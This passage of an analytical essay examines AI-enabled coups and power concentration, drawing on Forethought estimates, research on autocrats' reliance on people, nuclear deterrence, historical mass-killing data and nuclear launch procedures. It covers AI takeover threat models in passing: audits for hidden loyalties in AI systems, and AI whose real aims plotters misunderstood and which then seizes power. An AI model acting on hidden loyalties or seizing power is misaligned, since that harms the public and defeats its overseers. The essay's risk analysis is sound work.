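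Enforcement would include audits for hidden loyalties, tests by independent groups, and security strong enough to stop a company's own chief executive. To spread power, governments would buy military AI from several independent developers, and companies would share information about their systems with legislators and outside auditors. Sharing the systems themselves is harder, because some abilities would also help terrorists. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research.

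A leader bent on seizing power could remove many of these protections. The paper replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came along. The first point is weaker, because a head of government has many ways to put pressure on a supplier. The paper also acknowledges a military difficulty. A weapon that prevents coups must sometimes refuse an order that a commander insists is legal, and few armies will want a weapon that might do this in wartime.

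The biggest gap is that Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, although its analysis of the danger covers any kind of state. An autocrat who already controls the courts and the legislature has no reason to adopt these safeguards.

### An estimate of 23%

This gap matters more because of a later post in Forethought's newsletter, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). The pseudonymous writer estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and somebody solves the alignment problem. Solving it means getting AI systems to reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

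Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government would probably notice one of its own companies becoming a threat and could step in.

The figure is easy to misread because it applies only if both conditions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would get about 11.5% from this part of the calculation, before adding any risk from worlds where at least one condition fails. Forethought notes that in such a world, plotters might use AI whose real aims they had misunderstood, and rule only until the AI took power for itself.

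The inputs are also guesses. nonplus says the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model, which itself relies on more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it adds no data. The 80,000 Hours estimate of under 1% is for a narrower outcome, permanent totalitarian rule, and 25 people could control the future without running a totalitarian state. Still, the difference gives some idea of how far such estimates can diverge.

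Agreement among these studies is only weak evidence that they are right, because few people work on the subject and they know one another's work. Hadshar, for example, co-wrote the coup paper and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the post announcing the profile, describes it as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. The ranking of the routes deserves more trust than the percentages, because it rests on the fact that governments, unlike companies, already have armies, police and legal authority.

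### The people a ruler would still need

Political scientists who study dictatorships have raised a different objection. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), a summary of an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, Seva Gunitsky accepts that AI could free autocrats from an old problem by watching their subordinates or replacing them. Able subordinates are best placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to choose loyal but mediocre ones and govern badly as a result.

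But engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI. The ruler cannot check their work, and they could delay a warning or alter what he sees without anyone around him noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who installed and overthrew emperors. Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. When technology workers began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and gave their firms tax breaks.

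Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced AI models. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A ruler whose police depended on either model would have suddenly lost access to it.

Gunitsky and Forethought disagree mostly about technology. Gunitsky says that AI will need human engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced it would soon run itself. Forethought's scenarios assume that AI will do the engineering too. If Gunitsky is right, the compliance chain will get shorter but not disappear, and the people left in it will have unusual power. They could sabotage a murderous order only if they learned of it in time.

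*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) makes the related point that a regime with AI surveillance still needs people to make arrests, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong objection to claims about cameras and software, but a weak one to scenarios in which robots do the enforcing.

Even very accurate surveillance makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that any predictive system needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the state punishes innocent people and causes a backlash, but if it is high, the system misses real threats. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are plotting against the ruler, and the system catches 99% of plotters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens can also use AI. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive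 Politics of AI* that it helps activists organise and makes it far harder for autocrats to hide corruption.

Surveillance can make a compliance chain less likely to stop an order, even if it replaces nobody. Nagawa observes in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who work slowly, leak or refuse have long protected democracy. She expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies create new legal protections. In a hypothetical chain of 20 people, if fear of detection cut each person's chance of refusing from 5% to 1%, the chance of an order getting through would rise from about 36% to 82%.

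### Rival developers and Claude Mythos

Exclusive access lasts only while rivals stay behind. Forethought expects fewer competitors over time because costs are rising, because an early lead in automating AI research could reinforce itself, and because governments may merge projects for security. 80,000 Hours replies that this feedback loop might stall, and that competition for customers might keep strong models widely available.

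Copying also makes it harder for one group to stay far ahead in AI. In a process known as distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries do not need to break into American military systems, because they can extract what they need from the publicly released models those systems are built on. But rivals cannot distill a model that its developer never lets outsiders use, and those models matter most in the coup scenarios.

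This became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its staff, a small number of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. The partners, which included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

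Some writers on AI-enabled coups concluded that hacking had become a near-term route to power, because a small group could now disrupt critical systems with less expertise and fewer accomplices. Glasswing reduced that danger by giving defenders a head start, but it left one company to decide which organisations deserved protection and whom to trust with the tool, without agreed public rules.

Mythos made one step of the hacking scenario more credible. But the scenario also requires an army of autonomous weapons for hackers to take over, and a better hacking tool does not provide one. The June shutdown showed that a government could cut off a leading company's best models with a single order. This supports the view that a company would struggle to overcome its own government, and that the greater danger lies with whoever runs that government.

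### What AI could do to nuclear deterrence

Someone who seized control of one country would still not control the world. In their post introducing *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that the best strategy for somebody who wanted to rule the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI and expand from there. Hadshar's more cautious profile says there might be "a long path" between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions, since no government today makes them all.

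Nuclear weapons are one of the largest obstacles on that path. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that a country with better AI cannot safely force a rival to submit while the rival can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

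AI could help with each of these. It could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals to track missile trucks, and pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea. It could also look for weaknesses in command networks and help interceptors tell warheads from decoys.

But software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves over short distances, so an attacker would still have to spread sensors across huge areas of ocean to find submarines. Interceptors also need factories and launch sites, which rivals can see. And the attack has to work almost perfectly the first time, with no full rehearsal, because one surviving missile submarine could destroy many cities. If a rival had 200 separate launchers and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about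 13%. At 99.9% each it would be about 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of retaliation.

The harder objection to relying on deterrence is that AI could speed up weapons research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary research. It also predicts slower gains where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments, and testing a way to find submarines in the open ocean is surely such a case. Deterrence may therefore only delay a bid for world control.

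A country could use a technological lead to build military hardware in space. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether interceptors in orbit could break nuclear deterrence. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but not use it.

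The threatened state could also adapt by moving its missiles more often, adding decoys, or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Preparing for such a quick launch would protect deterrence but raise the risk of war by mistake. These measures would not protect people from their own government. A successful coup in a nuclear-armed state would give the coup's leaders the existing arsenal.

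### From seized power to mass killing

None of the routes above ends with a massacre. People stage coups to rule, and Forethought says only that the concentration of power afterwards "could lead to atrocities". Rulers could carry out mass killing only if they wanted to, had the means, and were obeyed by whoever or whatever had to do it. To cause extinction, they would also have to be able to reach people everywhere.

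The coup scenarios give the new rulers a motive for taking power but none for killing millions of people afterward. However, the rulers could then replace even their closest allies with AI. This could increase the danger, because they would no longer need the help of anyone who might talk them out of a terrible decision.

A few battalions of robots can hold a capital but cannot kill a large share of humanity. To do that, the plotters would have to inherit a nuclear arsenal or develop a new weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly treats human takeover and new destructive technologies as separate challenges.

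Compliance would depend on the AI systems. One that helped a president dissolve the legislature might still refuse to kill civilians if its developers had trained it to refuse and the president could not undo that training. If it had no such limits, this step would offer no protection.

A coup would also do nothing to extend the killing to remote places, or to rival states with weapons of their own.

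A rough calculation shows how much these steps matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both conditions on the 23% estimate are met, that one such group in 20 would attempt killing on the largest scale with adequate weapons and machines that would carry it out, and that one attempt in ten would kill everyone. The risk of extinction is then about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Apart from the 23%, these numbers are only illustrations, and the one-in-20 figure could be too low if ruthless people are more likely to win power. But the result is 400 times smaller than 23%, so quoting 23% as a risk of extinction would be a serious mistake.

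The calculation leaves out the risk of nuclear war before anyone has won. If a nuclear-armed state believed that a rival's AI would soon make its weapons useless, it might use them, or threaten to, while they still worked. Millions of people could then die, even if the rival's attempt at world control would have failed anyway.

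## The historical record of rulers with unchecked power

History is the main source of evidence about will, the part of the argument about what rulers choose to do. Governments have committed mass killings often enough that researchers can study statistically whether unchecked power made them more likely.

### Counting the dead

The political scientist R. J. Rummel gave the idea its best-known wording: "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". Rummel estimated that governments and similar groups murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in combat. This total includes deaths from a regime's reckless indifference to life, as in the Soviet labour camps.

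Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the deaths of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. Rummel's total for killings by all governments over 88 years is about a seventh of that.

Other estimates are much lower. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of more than 84 million civilians killed in genocides and mass killings since 1900. That is about half of Rummel's figure, even though it covers a longer period. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) estimated that genocide and political mass murder had killed 12 to 22 million people since the Second World War.

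Nobody has a precise count of the dead. Rummel worked from more than 8,000 published estimates of varying quality, and conceded that his figures for Mexico were little more than informed guesses. Harff says much the same about some of her own numbers. Her estimate for Pakistan's killings in 1971 ranges from one million to three million.

The researchers also count different things. A fourth study, *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006), goes back to 1820 and uses a broad definition that covers the killing of any substantial number of defenceless people.

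| Researchers | Period | What they count | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel | 1900–1987 | Murder by governments, including deaths from reckless indifference | 141 state regimes |
| Harff | 1955–2001 | Sustained policies intended to destroy a communal or political group, in whole or part | 37 episodes |
| Easterly and colleagues | 1820–1998 | Mass killing of defenceless people outside military action | 163 episodes |
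| Butcher and colleagues | 1946–2017 | Direct killing of at least 25 members of a targeted group in a year, by a government or an armed group | 201 episodes |

These definitions can change how a country's history is classified. Harff treats Sudan's whole civil war of 1956 to 1972 as political mass murder and puts the toll at 400,000 to 600,000. Butcher and colleagues found only two massacres in that war, both in 1965, that met their criteria. They also left out Angola's civil war, to which Harff attributes 500,000 victims, because disease and hunger caused most of the civilian deaths and neither side singled out one group.

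### Does unchecked power predict mass killing?

Rummel scored 214 regimes on a scale from fully democratic to fully totalitarian. The killing of a regime's own people rose steeply towards the totalitarian end. The correlation was 0.55, so the scale alone accounts for about 30% of the variation in the logarithm of the death toll. After adding wars, rebellions and a few other factors, he could account for nearly three quarters of the variation in total killing.

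Rummel found, however, that the killing of foreigners had little to do with the type of government. He argued that democracies at war give their armed forces secrecy and nearly absolute power within their own domain. This exception makes it harder to extend the slogan to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack would mostly kill foreigners and the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war is a democracy.

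Harff studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. She looked for differences between those 35 and the other 91 in the year before the killing started. Six factors mattered: autocracy, an earlier genocide, a ruling ideology that justifies persecuting some category of people, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and much recent upheaval.

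Autocracy had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of mass murder (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by 3.5. A country in crisis with none of the risk factors had a 2.8% chance of mass murder. With autocracy alone, the chance was about 9%, and with all six factors it was 90%. So an autocrat in a crisis was still unlikely to commit mass murder unless other risk factors were present.

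Harff's method probably understates how much democracy protects people, because every country in the sample was already in crisis, and full democracies rarely reach that point. But the model was not very accurate even on the cases used to build it. It identified 26 of the 35 mass murders, missing Idi Amin's Uganda among others, and raised 25 false alarms, so about half of its warnings were wrong. Hazlett (2011) tested it on more than ten years of new data in *New Lessons Learned?* and concluded that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments.

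Some researchers doubt that concentrated power is the main cause of mass murder. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) argues that upheavals that give rulers an opportunity predict it better than concentrated power does, and that involvement in civil war is the most consistent predictor. Nearly all of Harff's cases did begin during or just after an upheaval.

Easterly and colleagues found that mass killings were most frequent in countries in the second-highest quarter for democracy, not in the most autocratic ones. But the most democratic quarter accounted for only 0.1% of deaths from mass killings. Countries that kept a perfect democracy score for a whole decade were about two thirds less likely to have a mass killing that decade. Smaller improvements in democracy made no clear difference to how often mass killings happened, although in the 20th century they were associated with fewer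 deaths when killings did happen.

Democracies' record looks worse in the 19th century because the more democratic countries were conquering colonies. Easterly and colleagues note that the victims of democratic governments were mostly people who couldn't vote, such as colonial subjects and Native Americans. Elections restrain a government from killing its own voters, but people in a foreign city it targets can't vote in those elections.

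Butcher and colleagues write that regime type is not significantly related to killings by governments, but their own estimates are less clear-cut. The odds that a government would start such a killing were about a quarter as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The estimate for liberal democracies is so extreme and imprecise that the data probably included no killings by their governments. A statistical test can't reveal much when there are no cases, but their absence would still be evidence in liberal democracy's favour.

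Much of the dispute depends on the choice of data. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) ran the same kind of analysis on Rummel's cases and on Harff's. The type of government generally had a significant effect on when killing began in Rummel's data but not in Harff's. The claim that fully democratic governments kill far fewer of their own citizens still holds up fairly well, but the claim that each increase in unchecked power makes mass killing more likely does not.

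### The Great Leap Forward and Cambodia

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign of the late 1950s, ended in famine. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) counts it among the greatest atrocities in history. But it is missing from Harff's list, whose only Chinese entries are 65,000 deaths in 1959 and 400,000 to 850,000 deaths between 1966 and 1975. It is also missing from the five largest episodes that Easterly and colleagues identify, three of which took place in China.

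The definitions explain at least part of this. Harff requires an intention to destroy a group, and Butcher and colleagues require direct killing, so a famine caused by a ruler's policy can fall outside both, though Rummel's rule about reckless indifference could include it. Rummel's rule suits the argument about rulers better, because a leader who knowingly accepts a serious risk of mass death satisfies the will link. A count of only deliberate extermination will miss rulers who kill by persisting with a disastrous plan.

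In Cambodia, the intent is not in doubt. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, held power from April 1975 to January 1979. Harff puts the number of victims at 1.9 to 3.5 million, the highest estimate on her list. The regime killed political and class enemies, urban Chinese, and the Cham, a Muslim minority who posed no obvious threat to it. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, later told an interviewer that "ours was a clean regime" and blamed its failure on enemy spies.

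Neither disaster required an advanced weapon. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days, or 5,000 to 10,000 a day. Rulers who control the territory and have enough willing helpers can kill on this scale with very little technology. But they can kill only where their helpers can go, and each of these campaigns stopped at or near a border.

The regressions by Easterly and colleagues omit Cambodia and Rwanda because data on income or democracy were incomplete. They therefore exclude Pol Pot's rule, one of the most important cases for a statistical study of absolute power.

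### Leaders who bring their own helpers

A leader who orders mass murder risks that those told to carry it out will refuse. Some leaders face less of this risk. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, argues that revolutionaries who have fought their way to power arrive with a disciplined organisation whose members share their beliefs. They have usually purged the old army or built a new one, so they worry less than most autocrats that the forces they use against opponents will turn on them.

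Kim compared leaders in 162 countries between 1955 and 2004. Revolutionary leaders held office in 13% of the country-years (one country in one year) but began 18 of the 41 genocides and political mass murders. After adjusting for wars, instability, income and other differences, Kim estimated that a revolutionary leader had a 1.3% chance of starting one in any year, against 0.3% for other leaders. If those chances stayed constant over a 25-year reign, a revolutionary leader would have about a 28% chance of starting one, and any other leader about 7%.

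The risk from revolutionary leaders was high again many years after the revolution, when they had been in office long enough to consolidate their rule, so the chaos of revolution alone probably doesn't explain it. Leaders who seized power by other irregular means, such as coups, were not significantly more dangerous than leaders who took office normally. Among revolutionaries, the added danger came from those whose ideology excluded some group of people.

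Revolutionary leaders may kill more because they are more willing to, since people who start revolutions tolerate risk and have seen violence work, or because their helpers obey. Kim's results cannot separate these two explanations. If obedience is a large part of the reason, loyal AI systems could give an ordinary politician the obedient helpers that revolutionaries have so far had to gain by fighting a civil war.

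### Do malevolent people rise to power?

Althaus and Baumann think that the personalities of rulers deserve more attention. By malevolent people they mean those with strongly elevated levels of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
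- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering.

They argue that such people often gain power, and cite Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several others. Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to crave power, and the same traits may help them get it. Malevolence could therefore be much more common among dictators than among ordinary citizens. To take invented numbers, if one person in a hundred were malevolent in this sense and such people were ten times as likely as anyone else to become rulers, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent.

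The evidence for the claim is weaker than the list of names makes it look. Stalin and Mao never took personality tests, so biographers infer their traits from their actions. Those actions include the atrocities that the traits are meant to explain, so the reasoning is partly circular. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. American psychiatrists have a professional rule against diagnosing public figures they have not examined.

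A list of terrible rulers cannot show how common malevolence is among rulers generally. To find out, somebody would have to assess a random sample of rulers without knowing what they went on to do. Althaus and Baumann name some autocratic leaders who seemed more benevolent, including Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, but there are only a handful of examples on each side. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase the broader risks they discuss, such as great-power war.

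Kim's approach avoids some of these problems because anyone can check whether a leader came to power through a revolution, but this doesn't show what the leader was like as a person.

Screening candidates for power would also be difficult because the usual tests are interviews and questionnaires, and a clever manipulator can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann suspect that the most dangerous people control their impulses well and therefore never receive a diagnosis. They want researchers to develop measures that people cannot manipulate, perhaps ones that rely on asking a candidate's former colleagues.

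Even a correct diagnosis would not show that a ruler wanted to end the human race, since narcissists need admirers and sadists need victims. Althaus and Baumann have more plausible worries about recklessness, because psychopathic traits are associated with extreme risk-taking, and about leaders who make threats and refuse to compromise.

### Rulers usually want to survive

The main objection to the argument is that rulers want to live and keep ruling. No state has ever tried to exterminate humanity, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Even the worst rulers on record mostly killed for a purpose that required other people to survive.

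Specialists in genocide broadly support this view of the killers. E-International Relations' *Forecasting Genocide* quotes the sociologist Helen Fein, who called genocide "usually a rational act" because the perpetrators calculate their chances of success. Many of the scholars Kim reviews see mass killing as a deliberate policy for holding on to power. Butcher and colleagues think most perpetrators want to expel a group or frighten it into submission, and that very few try to kill all its members. Even the Nazis did not succeed in destroying an entire people.

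Rulers who kill to stay in power need to leave people alive to rule. Each of these campaigns also divided people into those who had to die and those the killers claimed to be acting for, and extinction would kill both groups. The historical record therefore gives almost no support to the idea that a ruler would set out to kill everyone.

The historical record is less reassuring about rulers who gamble, and Kim's revolutionaries reached power because they took risks that more cautious people would have refused. Nuclear-armed states also seem to be at risk of mass killing. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks countries by their risk of a new episode in which a government or armed group kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are among the top 30: India, Pakistan, Russia and China. The ranking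 concerns killings inside a country, so it doesn't imply that any of the four is likely to attack another country with nuclear weapons.

### Hitler in 1945

The wish to survive restrains only rulers who think they can survive. In 1950, Szilard worried about a leader who was already losing, and the clearest example of such a leader is Hitler in the last months of the Second World War.

In March 1945 Hitler issued a demolition order, which Albert Speer, the armaments minister, obstructed. According to Glad, a scholar of tyranny, Hitler wanted churches, schools, hospitals and livestock destroyed as the Allies closed in on Berlin, and he wanted the whole leadership of the German air force hanged. He also considered announcing the execution of captured British airmen to provoke the Allies into bombing German cities in revenge.

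An order is good evidence of what a ruler was prepared to do, but a wish or passing idea that other people recalled is much weaker evidence. Speer later claimed to have known long before the end that Hitler was "building to destroy", but he was judging with hindsight, and after serving Hitler to the end he had good reason to distance himself from him. His claims about his own resistance call for the same caution.

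If the reports are broadly right, Hitler stopped caring whether his own country outlived him. That would mean a ruler may not always want to leave people alive to rule. The reports do not show that Hitler wanted to kill all of humanity, and he had no weapon that could have done it.

The episode is also evidence about whether officials will carry out a ruler's destructive orders. Demolishing a country's bridges, factories and power stations takes many people and many days, which gives officials time to argue, delay and deliberately lose paperwork. A minister who no longer believes in the cause can prevent much of the destruction in that time. Nuclear launch procedures allow only minutes, so Speer's example gives much less reason to expect that officials would stop a launch.

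### How much a short record can prove

Kim's data cover 6,417 country-years in which no leader tried to exterminate humanity. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible chance per trial at about 3/n. Here that is about 0.05% a year for each leader. Across 162 countries, a rate that high would mean about a 7% chance each year that at least one leader tries.

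The historical record does not support even this limit. The years are not independent, because the same leaders appear in many of them. More importantly, almost none of these leaders had the means to destroy humanity, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done with a doomsday weapon. Only the roughly 500 ruler-years of the nuclear-armed states provide much evidence, and they are too few to rule out even a yearly chance of 0.5%. The arguments about survival suggest that the true figure is far lower, but the record alone cannot prove it.

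The historical record is also subject to a selection effect, because people can only study a history in which humanity survived. Most attempts to kill everyone would presumably fail, however, and leave many witnesses. The absence of failed attempts is therefore evidence that rulers seldom, if ever, want to kill everyone.

The record is much more informative about lesser crimes, because there are so many cases. Anderton and Brauer put the average at nearly two new mass atrocities a year since 1900. We can therefore predict fairly well how often they happen, but not how many people they kill. Easterly and colleagues found that five of their 163 episodes, all in China, the Soviet Union or Germany, accounted for 71% of the deaths. A researcher with data only from other countries would have had little reason to expect killing on that scale.

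## Who can order mass destruction today, and what AI already does for governments

The rulers whose restraint matters most today are the leaders of the nine states with nuclear weapons. All of them depend on other people to carry out a launch, but states differ in how many people are needed and whether any of them may refuse. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the nine systems as far as outsiders know them. It distinguishes the authority to order a strike, which one person often holds, from the ability to carry it out, which one person almost never has.

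Every nuclear-armed state faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always work when the legitimate leader gives the order, and never otherwise. To prevent unauthorized use, states commonly require two people to act together at each step. This stops a rogue officer from starting a war, but it gives little protection against a rogue leader, because the officers' job is to carry out the leader's orders.

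### Nine systems of command

The warhead numbers in this table are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). They exclude retired weapons awaiting dismantling. The rest of the table comes from Lewis and Tertrais and describes the position in 2019.

| State | Who can order use | Who else takes part | Usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Officers who authenticate the order | 3,700 |
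| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, who may each have to contribute a code | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official, who authenticate the order | 225 |
| France | President alone | Head of the president's military staff, who probably enters a second code | 290 |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Possibly the Communist Party's top committee | 620 |
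| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | National security adviser | 190 |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and officers, chaired by the prime minister | Head of the nuclear planning staff | 170 |
| Israel | Prime minister, with at least one other person | Probably the defence minister | 90 |
| North Korea | Supreme leader alone | Unknown | 60 |

The United States, France and North Korea are the clearest cases of sole authority, in which one person may order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. India's council is the only body that can authorise a strike, but it is probably a weaker check than this suggests, because Indian military doctrine published in 2017 says the final decision rests solely with the prime minister. Pakistan's committee aims for consensus but can fall back on a majority vote.

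France has an unusual safeguard, a separate "security chain" that checks that any order comes from the president and that the forces carry it out exactly. In most cases this chain includes a special unit of the military police. British submarines don't have the coded locks that other countries use. Their safeguard is the number of crew who have to act together, which the government argues makes locks unnecessary.

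Some of these arrangements have changed since 2019. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic, immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, put the army chief at the head of all the armed forces and an army officer in charge of a new strategic command. In China, purges had removed most of the generals on the Central Military Commission by early 2026, so the commission is probably a weaker check on Xi than it was.

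### From a president's decision to a launch

In the United States, only the president has the legal authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) explain in *A Sobering Duty*. The president doesn't have to consult anyone first. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order once it is given.

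Lewis and Tertrais describe the steps that follow. A person could refuse at each of them, though with different effects:

1. The president chooses a plan. A military aide carries a satchel known as the "football", which contains a book of strike options. Advisers may object and the aide could stall, but neither has a veto.
2. The president contacts the command centre at the Pentagon and proves his identity. An officer there, usually the deputy director of operations, reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card called the "biscuit". This officer could refuse to accept the order.
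3. Staff turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters. It gives the plan, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons. The people who write and send the message could refuse.
4. The message normally passes through Strategic Command in Nebraska on its way to the forces. Officers there could refuse to pass it on, but a command aircraft can take over.
5. Crews check the message against a sealed card in a safe. For land-based missiles, four officers in two underground capsules turn their keys at the same time. On a submarine, the captain and three other officers have to take part. Any of them could refuse.

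Accounts conflict on whether the order must go through the defence secretary. In 2017 a senior Pentagon official testified that the chain of command runs through the secretary, but William Perry, a former defence secretary, says the order can go straight to the commanders. In either case the secretary cannot veto it. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, reportedly told the military to clear any emergency order from President Nixon with him or Henry Kissinger. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) noted that he had no legal authority to intervene.

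The last step involves the most people but offers the least protection, because one crew's refusal doesn't stop the others from launching. Suppose five capsules, each with two officers, can launch the same group of missiles, and any two capsules are enough. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the launch goes ahead 99.96% of the time. Even with a 50% chance of refusal, it goes ahead 37% of the time. If all ten officers had to agree, it would go ahead 60% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Counting the people involved therefore exaggerates the protection they give. Lewis and Tertrais add that in some circumstances the two officers in a single capsule can launch as many as 50 missiles.

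Submarines concentrate the danger even more. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles, each with an average of four or five warheads, so one obedient crew could fire 80 to 100 warheads, about as many as Israel has.

A refusal would therefore do the most good before the message goes out. But few people are involved at that stage, and they have only minutes. Backup command posts can also replace the ones that fail. The military designed them to survive an enemy attack, but they could also let an order bypass an officer who refused to pass it on.

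Lewis and Tertrais say that having several people in the chain raises the possibility that somebody would resist an unexpected, unlawful order. At least one American submarine captain has said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification. During a crisis the same order would look much more normal, and the captain would have less reason to question it.

### Harold Hering's question

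In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated helicopter pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training in California to join a nuclear missile crew. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. He wasn't satisfied with the answers and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed. The Air Force told the board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and his career ended in 1975. He later drove trucks and then worked as a counsellor.

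People still disagree about what Hering was prepared to do. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had attached personal conditions to carrying out an order. Hering insisted that he had always been willing to turn the key. He said he had assumed that somebody checked the president's decision, and that he only wanted to know how.

His question had no good answer, because the launch procedure checks only that the order comes from the president. The Air Force removed him merely for asking, which also suggests that launch crews are less likely to refuse orders than officers in general, though one case from half a century ago isn't enough to estimate how much less likely.

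### Orders given in advance

An enemy could exploit sole authority by killing the leader first. Governments have responded with pre-delegation, giving other people permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances.

In 1957, President Eisenhower secretly authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or cut their communications. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, passed this authority on to his own subordinates on similar terms. Communications from Hawaii to Washington and to bases further west failed for part of nearly every day, so one of Eisenhower's conditions, lost communications, was often met in peacetime. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and the government didn't officially confirm it until 1998.

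Until October 1968, an American plan called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him out of contact. The plan applied even if the attack used only conventional weapons, and no matter which country was responsible. President Johnson replaced it with a limited response against the country that had attacked.

The United States appears to have withdrawn most of these permissions after the Cold War, though the current rules are secret. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the captain of each of the four missile submarines. In the past, prime ministers have been able to tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

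Russia's system of last resort is Perimetr, which many writers call Dead Hand. Lewis and Tertrais use that name only for a fully automatic version that people imagined in the 1980s but nobody built. Perimetr works only if three conditions hold:

- The political leadership or the General Staff has already switched it on.
- There have been confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian territory.
- All contact with the political and military leaders has been lost.

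Officers on duty can then launch rockets that transmit the order to the surviving forces. Herman Kahn's doomsday machine had a computer in place of these officers, so a false alarm might have set it off, whereas the officers have a chance to stop one.

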